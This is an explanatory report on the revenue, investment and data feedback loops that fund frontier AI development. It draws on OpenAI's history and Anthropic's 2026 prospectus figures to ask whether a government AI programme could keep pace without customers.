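# Revenue and deployment feedback loops in commercial AI, and whether a state programme could do without them

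## What the feedback loop is and how AI companies came to depend on it

AI companies sell access to their models, and the proceeds help pay for the chips and staff needed to build the next ones. Rising sales also attract investment, and records of everyday use show where the models succeed and fail. The industry calls this a "flywheel", after the heavy wheel that stores the energy of each push. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, applied the term to her company in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. A government that built models for its own use would have no customers, so its chances of keeping up would depend partly on how much of the industry's speed comes from the flywheel.

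### What a frontier model costs, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Chips run the model on data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every request.

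A developer needs chips, researchers and data. "Compute" means the computing capacity, in chips and running time, used to develop or run models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard data-centre chip made by Nvidia) at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Some of that capacity serves customers. The rest is research compute, which is used for experiments, generating data and training, including the final training run that produces the released version.

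Researchers decide which experiments are worth the computing power. The training data is mostly text at first, and then material produced specifically for training. According to OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to guide further training.

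Nearly all of this spending comes before the first sale. Friar wrote that securing compute on the largest scale takes commitments years in advance. The model series behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November, initially free of charge. By the time a model earns money, its maker is already paying for a larger successor, because developers have found that more training compute tends to yield a more capable model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Chips' performance for the price improves by only about 30 per cent a year. A model can therefore earn back its full cost and still leave its maker well short of the money needed to build the next one.

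### Three loops

Three separate cycles make up the flywheel:

- Revenue loop: a better model → more sales → more money for compute → a better model.
- Financing loop: growing sales → higher expectations among investors → capital beyond what sales provide → more compute → a better model → growing sales.
- Data loop: more use → more records of what users ask for, correct and reject → better training material → a better model → more use.

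Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $1 billion of its founders' and investors' money on a model that writes software. In the first year programmers pay $2.5 billion to use it. Inference, sales staff and support cost $1.5 billion, which leaves $1 billion. That would pay for another model like the first, but the next one will cost $3 billion. Investors have seen sales climb from nothing, so they put in the missing $2 billion in return for shares. The company also uses records of which suggestions programmers kept and which they deleted to train the new model. The new model finishes jobs that the old one got wrong, customers who had held back sign up, and sales reach $7 billion. This completes one turn of the loop, and the next begins with a model that will cost $9 billion.

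Any step in the loop can fail. A better model may not sell more if a rival's is just as good and cheaper. Serving the extra customers may use up all the extra revenue. Tripling the research budget may produce a disappointing improvement, and investors who expected more may then decline to invest again.

Friar described the revenue loop much as above, from compute to research to products to adoption to revenue and back to compute, and supported it with figures for OpenAI's growth from 2023 to 2025. Data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9, and annualized revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Capacity and revenue rose together, but this is weak evidence that better models caused the growth. A company with ten times as much business needs far more chips for inference even if its research has made no progress. Friar explained the figures by saying that available compute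 limits how many customers OpenAI can serve, which is a different mechanism from research making the product better.

The revenue figures are also hard to compare. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. A company that took in $100 million last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. Companies calculate it differently, and in a fast-growing business the choice of month greatly affects the result. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2023 at $1 billion, half of Friar's figure for the same year.

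The cycle is what You and Bye call the "compute feedback loop", and they count the investment that revenue attracts as part of it. Revenue and investment are worth separating, since a company can have one without the other, as OpenAI did for a while when it had investment but no revenue.

### From donations to sales

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), said that its researchers could better focus on benefiting humanity because they did not need to generate a financial return. Backers had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" in the next few years.

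At that stage the founders did not think of compute as the main constraint. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that large clusters of chips were well worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Both emails are in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In the second, Sutskever wrote that compute could be used to run many experiments side by side or one big experiment quickly, and he credited the big, quick experiments with 95 per cent of progress. In earlier years a large cluster had not helped with a single experiment, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. New methods had since let researchers use hundreds of graphics processors (the chips that do most of the computing in AI) to run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could manage in similar time.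 The smallest cluster needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. OpenAI was running into this problem while training a program to play the video game Dota 2.

In July 2017 Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of at most $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for a year. He thought spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially every year, but that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as a system that masters more fields at expert level than any one person. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

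OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than donations brought in. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the non-profit raised in total less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which Musk predicts that donors will "run to the hills" on hearing a figure of $10 billion. In January 2018, after talks with possible backers, Brockman wrote to Musk that there was appetite for donations and "very large appetite" for investments.

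The same notes suggest that the founders in 2017 were worried about future costs more than a current shortage of money. Brockman estimated that the laboratory would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Sutskever had written in July that the shortage was of smart people trying out ideas.

The founders considered other ways to raise the money besides selling products. They thought about selling digital tokens to raise $10 billion, but dropped the idea. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have meant an immediate budget of $1 billion and rapid growth after that. The founders turned down this offer of a single rich patron because the team did not want to work at Tesla, and they had already refused Musk sole control.

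OpenAI chose which of these documents to publish, and redacted parts of them, while Musk was suing it for betraying its non-profit purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 only because he had filed too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether the change of structure was proper. But the two sides agreed at the time about how much money OpenAI needed. Musk wrote in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

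In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced the for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The company had about 100 employees and still meant to develop technology, "not commercial products". In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Brockman conceded in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* (2019) that a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost of compute, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. It now had far more outside capital than donors had ever provided, and practically no sales. Investors were paying for the prospect of AGI, so their money began to arrive before there was any sales growth to attract it.

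That position lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface (API) through which other companies' software could send text to its GPT-3 models and get text back. The reasons it gave in OpenAI (2020), *OpenAI API*, were mostly financial. Commercial products were one way to secure enough funding, and the models were very expensive to run. OpenAI also wanted to see what went wrong when people used its systems, which was an early version of the data loop. Productization, the work of turning a model into something that customers can buy and rely on, also gave its researchers some help, because many of OpenAI's own teams had begun to use the interface, which spared them engineering problems and left more time for research.

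According to an estimate by You and Bye, GPT-3 earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, too little to pay for much of a successor. Then, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback and learn about the model's weaknesses. Friar has since written that nobody predicted the scale of what followed. Revenue grew more than tenfold, and it makes sense to speak of a substantial revenue loop at OpenAI only from this point on.

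The company's legal form has moved in the same direction. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original non-profit kept about 26 per cent and Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. By the middle of 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion.

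### An engine or a burden

In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk and Sutskever the path he then expected, in three stages: a research non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit with its own hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". A state programme in this sense is AI development that a government pays for and directs, with no need to sell the models. There are two opposite views of how fast such a programme would move.

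On one view, a state programme would lack the feedback loop that drives commercial AI. A good model would not by itself increase the next budget, so officials would have to argue for the increase before a legislature. The programme would also have no investors to add money and no mass of users to learn from. OpenAI's years as a non-profit partly support this view, since donors who believed in the project gave about a seventh of the sum announced at the start. But a treasury can spend far more than any group of donors, so OpenAI's experience is limited evidence of how a state programme would fare.

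On the other view, having no customers would free the state programme of a burden. Chips cannot train models while they are answering customers' requests, and engineers who keep a paid service running are not doing research. OpenAI had a similar worry about changing its focus in 2019, when it had the most direct experience of working without customers.

The invented software company shows how both views could be partly right. It spent $1.5 billion on serving programmers, but without them it would have had neither the $1 billion left over nor the $2 billion from investors. A government could give its own laboratory $3 billion for the second model without spending $1.5 billion on serving customers. But it would need another way to learn what the company learned from the programmers' corrections, and a year or so later it would have to find $9 billion.

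## How revenue pays for the next model

The invented software company kept $1 billion of its first $2.5 billion in sales for research. Real figures of this kind became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. A company must publish its accounts in a prospectus before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covered the period to the end of June, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added July to September. The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited.

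Anthropic's sales came to $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The first half of 2026 brought in $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as the same months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of that came from businesses that pay for what they use, so sales can grow without new customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent for September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. That fits the first step of the revenue loop, but it would also fit customers slowly finding more uses for models they already had.

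### Where a dollar of sales goes

The first cost to come out of revenue is the cost of serving customers. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of answering customers' requests, at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of sales. That leaves a gross margin of 85 per cent, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Cost of revenue had risen 135 per cent from a year earlier, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when sales were $1.16 billion. The gross margin then was only about 12 per cent.

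An outside estimate also shows a rise, but from a higher starting point. R&D World reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in May that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The margin rose partly because each token (the small unit of text that models read and write) had become cheaper to produce.

The 85 per cent figure may still be too high. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the marketplace's cut as an expense. If it books that expense under selling costs rather than cost of revenue, it keeps less than 85 cents of each dollar after paying the marketplace and delivering the service.

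Research is the largest cost, but press reports of it conflict. Kahn writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the half-year on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that lower sum as the total for all purposes, including serving customers. Both cannot be right, because the research share cannot exceed the total. The lower figure also agrees with the later accounts. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves exactly $8.945 billion for the first half.

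The most likely explanation is that $9.7 billion is the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. Pay is a large expense at Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $693 million for the half but reported a profit of $1.6 billion excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. Kahn does not reproduce the table behind the $9.7 billion, so the conflict cannot be fully settled without the filing's breakdown of research spending.

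If this reading is right, research compute is roughly $6.5 billion, which is the $8.9 billion of total compute minus the $2.4 billion cost of revenue. This assumes that cost of revenue consists entirely of compute and that all other compute goes to research. Both assumptions are a little off. Cost of revenue probably includes some support staff and payment fees, which would make research compute larger than $6.5 billion. The remaining compute may include free users' requests, which would make research compute smaller.

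On these figures, Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar of sales on research compute and another 20 cents on researchers' pay and other research costs. It spent $4.9 billion, or 30 cents per dollar, on everything else, such as marketing and administration. Including the 15 cents for serving customers, costs came to about $1.04 for each dollar of sales.

Anthropic had about $9.0 billion of sales revenue left after paying for everything except research, which would cover 93 per cent of its research budget. The remaining 7 per cent is its operating loss, which disappears if share-based pay, a non-cash cost, is excluded.

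### When sales overtook compute

Anthropic tracks how many dollars of revenue it earns for each dollar it spends on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of the prospectus, puts this ratio at 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The table extends the series with figures from Parekh, Rijo, Sacra and EconoTimes. Some entries are calculated from published figures, either as the difference between totals or as revenue divided by the ratio.

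| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Sacra warns that the compute column covers research as well as serving, so the ratio does not measure profit per request. A company could raise the ratio by cutting research. Anthropic's total compute spending instead almost doubled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and the ratio tripled because revenue grew nearly sixfold in the same six months.

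Throughout 2025, sales did not cover the compute bill, let alone salaries, and investors paid the difference. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Parekh's figures. The company has spent a great deal, though by 2026 most of that money came from customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is therefore mistaken in concluding that the company "has spent very little money".

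Customers began to cover all of Anthropic's spending at roughly the start of 2026, judging by its cash figures. Operating cash flow is the cash received from customers minus the cash spent on running the business, including research. It was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with minus $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $482 million of this on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. If it had used $9.4 billion of investors' money in total by June, it must have used nearly $13 billion by the end of 2025, before the 2026 surplus replaced some of it. Its sales up to then came to about $5 billion. Customers had therefore paid for about 28 per cent of Anthropic's spending up to the end of 2025, and for all of it in the following six months. The calculation is crude because revenue and cash receipts do not arrive at the same time, but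 the change is far too large for timing to explain.

Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the same half-year involved no cash payment. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. This part of the loss did not affect what Anthropic could spend on research.

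Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, but its compute spending rose 78 per cent, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company gave two main reasons in its amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year ones, and it had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

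Falling prices were a smaller problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Adding it back would raise the third quarter's ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, so price cuts explain about a sixth of the drop from 2.08. Operating cash flow stayed positive at about $2.7 billion for the quarter.

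Anthropic started the quarter with more than $130 billion in hand and still paid a premium for short-term contracts on chips it could use at once. It could evidently raise money and win customers faster than it could obtain ordinary long-term capacity. Data centres take years to plan and build, and in 2026 much of the extra revenue arrived before there was enough cheap compute to spend it on, so some of Anthropic's spending bought less compute per dollar. It is unclear how much of the short-term compute went to research and how much to serving customers.

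### OpenAI's two revenue figures

OpenAI has filed its own prospectus confidentially, so the public cannot inspect its accounts in the same way. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the figure to $50 billion in October.

The two figures come from different ways of counting sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps, say, $20. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so it records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales and would record only its $80 share. Both methods follow American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI's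 $70 billion figure was "grossed up" for investors who wanted to compare the company with Anthropic.

Either method leaves the same $80 to spend on chips and researchers, but the ratio of revenue to compute changes. If the sale in this example required $50 of compute, Anthropic would report $2 of revenue per dollar of compute and OpenAI would report $1.60. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's is $50 billion, but on the same accounting basis the two figures are closer to $80 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI.

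Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its recorded revenue for the year was about half that. Recorded revenue is the relevant figure for the revenue loop, because only money already earned can pay for research without help from investors.

The most detailed public breakdown of OpenAI's costs is for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference, and had about $3.7 billion in revenue. Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves $1.9 billion, enough to cover 38 per cent of research compute before salaries. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. It probably excludes Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products.

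The table applies the same calculation to Anthropic, with sums in billions of dollars. The last column shows how much of its research compute costs Anthropic could have covered from sales after subtracting serving costs, but not pay or marketing.

| Company and period | Sales | Cost of serving | Research compute | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 1.3 | about 10% |
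| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 6.5 | about 210% |

In early 2025, Anthropic depended on investors to fund its research even more than OpenAI had the year before. In early 2026, its sales could have paid for its research compute twice over, and the surplus paid for salaries and nearly everything else.

There is no published figure for OpenAI's operating loss in 2026, but its compute spending alone implies a large one. Its revenue run rate rose from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in October 2026, so its sales for the calendar year will probably be between $35 billion and $40 billion. If it spends the $50 billion on compute that Brockman expected, compute will cost at least $10 billion more than its sales, before salaries are counted.

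The share of OpenAI's research that those sales could cover depends on how much of the $50 billion goes to serving users. If serving takes a quarter, as it did in 2024, sales could pay for 60 to 73 per cent of research compute. If it takes half, which is possible for a company with more than a billion weekly users, they could pay for 40 to 60 per cent. These are rough upper limits, because they leave nothing for salaries. OpenAI therefore still seems to need investors to keep its research at the present level, while Anthropic in 2026 seems to have needed them mainly to grow.

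### Sales against the rising cost of training

Part of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, so its figures alone overstate how quickly money is flowing into frontier research as a whole. You and Bye therefore combine the two companies' run rates. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose 3.5-fold from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. OpenAI accounted for a little over $40 billion of the August total and Anthropic for a reported $65 billion.

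The sum mixes gross and net accounting, and Anthropic's share of it doubled in 2026, which slightly inflates the growth. If cloud companies keep a fifth of the payments made through their marketplaces, and half of Anthropic's sales are made there, the increase for 2026 falls from 3.5-fold to about 3.4-fold.

The revenue loop depends on how sales compare with the cost of the next model. Training compute is growing four to five times a year, while chips provide about 30 per cent more compute for the same money each year, so the cost of training rises between 3.1 and 3.8 times a year. The two companies' combined sales grew at about that pace in 2024, a little faster in 2025 and much faster in 2026. Sales have therefore kept up with the cost of training so far, but it is uncertain whether they can continue to do so.

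### What the research budget buys

Training is only a small part of what sales have to pay for. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 has two components. Press reports put training at $3 billion. They also gave $1 billion for "research compute", which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion as spent in 2024. It adds the two components together because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where the company draws the line between training and research.

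Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of the research total.

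The other nine-tenths went to work that customers never see directly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various sizes, producing artificial training data, testing ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. If Anthropic divided its research compute the same way, about 4 cents of each dollar of its 2026 sales would have gone into the final runs of released models and about 36 cents into this other work.

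Anthropic divided its compute spending between research and serving in the first half of 2026 much as OpenAI did in 2024. Research took about 73 per cent at Anthropic and about 74 per cent at OpenAI, though both estimates are rough and such close agreement is partly luck. A year earlier, Anthropic's research share was only about 56 per cent by the same method. Over that year, its revenue grew fourteenfold while serving costs only a little more than doubled, so serving more customers did not crowd out research, and research compute grew about fivefold.

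Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual in spending only a small share of its research compute on final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in one year and Z.ai $216 million. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many calculations each final run needed and convert this into dollars using assumptions about chip speed, idle time and rental prices.

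Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of spending on research compute at MiniMax, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. They were a minority of that spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI's research budget was more than twenty times the size of the others'. Their share of the computation itself is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

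Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can read published research, train on the output of leading models or learn from a rival's product that something is possible. If so, most of what a leader buys with its revenue is knowledge that others can later get for less, and followers should be able to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, because its share of compute in final runs is close to OpenAI's.

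Much of MiniMax's difference also comes from one product line, its Hailuo video generators. Without their final runs, its share falls to about 12 per cent, nearly the same as Z.ai's. The true share for MiniMax's other models is somewhat higher, because this calculation still includes Hailuo's experiments in the research total. However, three companies with such wide margins of error give only weak evidence about how much a follower saves.

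## How investors' expectations add to the budget

Customers paid for all of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, but only part of OpenAI's. Even Anthropic's sales this year could not cover all the data centres it will need in 2028, which builders have to start now. Investors and lenders make up the difference in return for a share of the sales they expect years ahead. Some will fund a company on its prospects alone, as they did with Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that sells nothing. When a company has customers, investors judge its prospects largely by how fast its sales are growing.

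### A small change in growth

Suppose a laboratory has sales of $10 billion this year, and investors expect sales to double every year for four years. They expect a quarter of sales to be profit by then, and the laboratory to be worth 25 times that profit. They want a return of 20 per cent a year for the risk, so they divide the future value by 1.2 four times to find what the laboratory is worth today. The last column of the table changes only the growth rate.

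| | Sales grow 100% a year | Sales grow 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales next year | $20bn | $18bn |
| Sales in four years | $160bn | $105bn |
| Profit in four years | $40bn | $26bn |
| Value in four years | $1,000bn | $656bn |
| Value today | $482bn | $316bn |
| Money raised by selling 5% | $24bn | $16bn |

Next year's sales are a tenth lower, but the gap widens each year, so the company's value today falls by a third. If the company sells 5 per cent of its shares, it raises $8 billion less, four times the $2 billion of lost sales. The difference is even greater for the research budget, because serving costs would have taken some of the sales revenue, whereas the company can spend all the money from investors on research.

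This multiple depends on investors changing their minds about future growth. If they thought the weak year was temporary and still expected sales to double every year after it, the company's value would fall by only a tenth, and it would raise about $2 billion less. Anthropic experienced a mild version of this in October 2026. Its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, but by Mowshowitz's reading of prediction markets, the news lowered its valuation by only about 4 per cent, because investors already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

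### Selling shares

Anthropic raised far more from investors in 2026 than it earned from customers. Octagon AI reports that the company raised $30 billion in a private round, a sale of new shares to selected investors, at a valuation of $380 billion. On 28 May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors received 7 to 8 per cent of the company each time, but the second round raised more than twice as much. Investors in that round paid about $20 for each dollar of Anthropic's annual run-rate revenue, which had just passed $47 billion.

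Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic then enlarged the offer and set the price at $83. According to Anthropic (2026), buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore received $117.6 billion before fees in return for roughly 8 per cent of the company. This was three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. The $81 billion figure in many press reports leaves out the suppliers' purchase and the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

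Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price. At that price, the shares Anthropic had just sold would have raised about $40 billion more, which exceeds its revenue from January to September, though it might not have found buyers for all of them.

Anthropic already had more than $130 billion in hand, so it did not need this money for its current bills. The money matters more for future compute, because suppliers and landlords are more willing to accept a ten-year commitment from a customer with $250 billion in the bank.

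### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The seven suppliers that bought shares in Anthropic in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Their shares carry no votes, but the suppliers have a commercial reason to invest because Anthropic will spend much of its money on chips, memory and data-centre capacity that they sell.

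Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory spends the money on the chip maker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect exchanged those chips for shares priced at $10 billion, and the laboratory has got the chips without spending any of its revenue. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from outside the two companies. If the laboratory later fails, the chip maker loses a large customer as well as the value of its shares in the laboratory.

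Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes such ties with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which invests in Anthropic and is also its supplier, competitor and customer. Some suppliers also lend. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's financing consists of notes that cover Anthropic's rent on chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A dollar of rent deferred for five years on those terms becomes a debt of $1.54.

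Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. This makes the link between revenue and financing contractual, so slower sales could directly reduce the capital Anthropic receives, whatever other investors think of the company.

Circular money will fund only a minority of Anthropic's spending. Anthropic has promised to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Even if all $26 billion from the seven suppliers went back to them, it would cover 37 per cent of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

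### Bonds and the profits of older businesses

Google and Meta can pay for new models with profits from advertising businesses they built long before chatbots, so they do not have to persuade outside investors to fund each one. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Google's cloud business had revenue of $20 billion in the first quarter, or about $80 billion a year at that rate, which would cover less than half of the planned spending even if the business had no costs.

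Like a treasury, such a parent company can pay for several generations of models before they earn anything, as long as its managers believe that AI will either enlarge the old business or destroy it. But even these companies are reaching the limit of what they can pay for from their own cash. According to a June estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

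Bonds fill part of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Laboratories such as Anthropic benefit without issuing these bonds, because the cloud companies spend the money on data centres and rent out the capacity.

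### Borrowing against future rent

Frontier laboratories now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, and some observers expect the supply of capital to limit the growth of compute. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) tests this on Anthropic in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion investment in American compute infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

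The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this one transaction, rather than Anthropic. It borrows from investors led by funds under the asset manager Apollo, buys the chips, and repays the loans with rent from Anthropic, which promises to lease the chips for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stops paying, they can recover money by selling the chips.

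Broadcom, which profits when laboratories use more TPUs, has agreed to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and is repaid only after the protected debt. It carries 8.5 per cent interest, against 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part, which is $24 billion. Paying the higher rate on that $24 billion would add $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because part of the higher rate compensates lenders for being repaid last.

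Five projects borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, the debt for one project, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 per cent interest. Hutcheson attributes the rate partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

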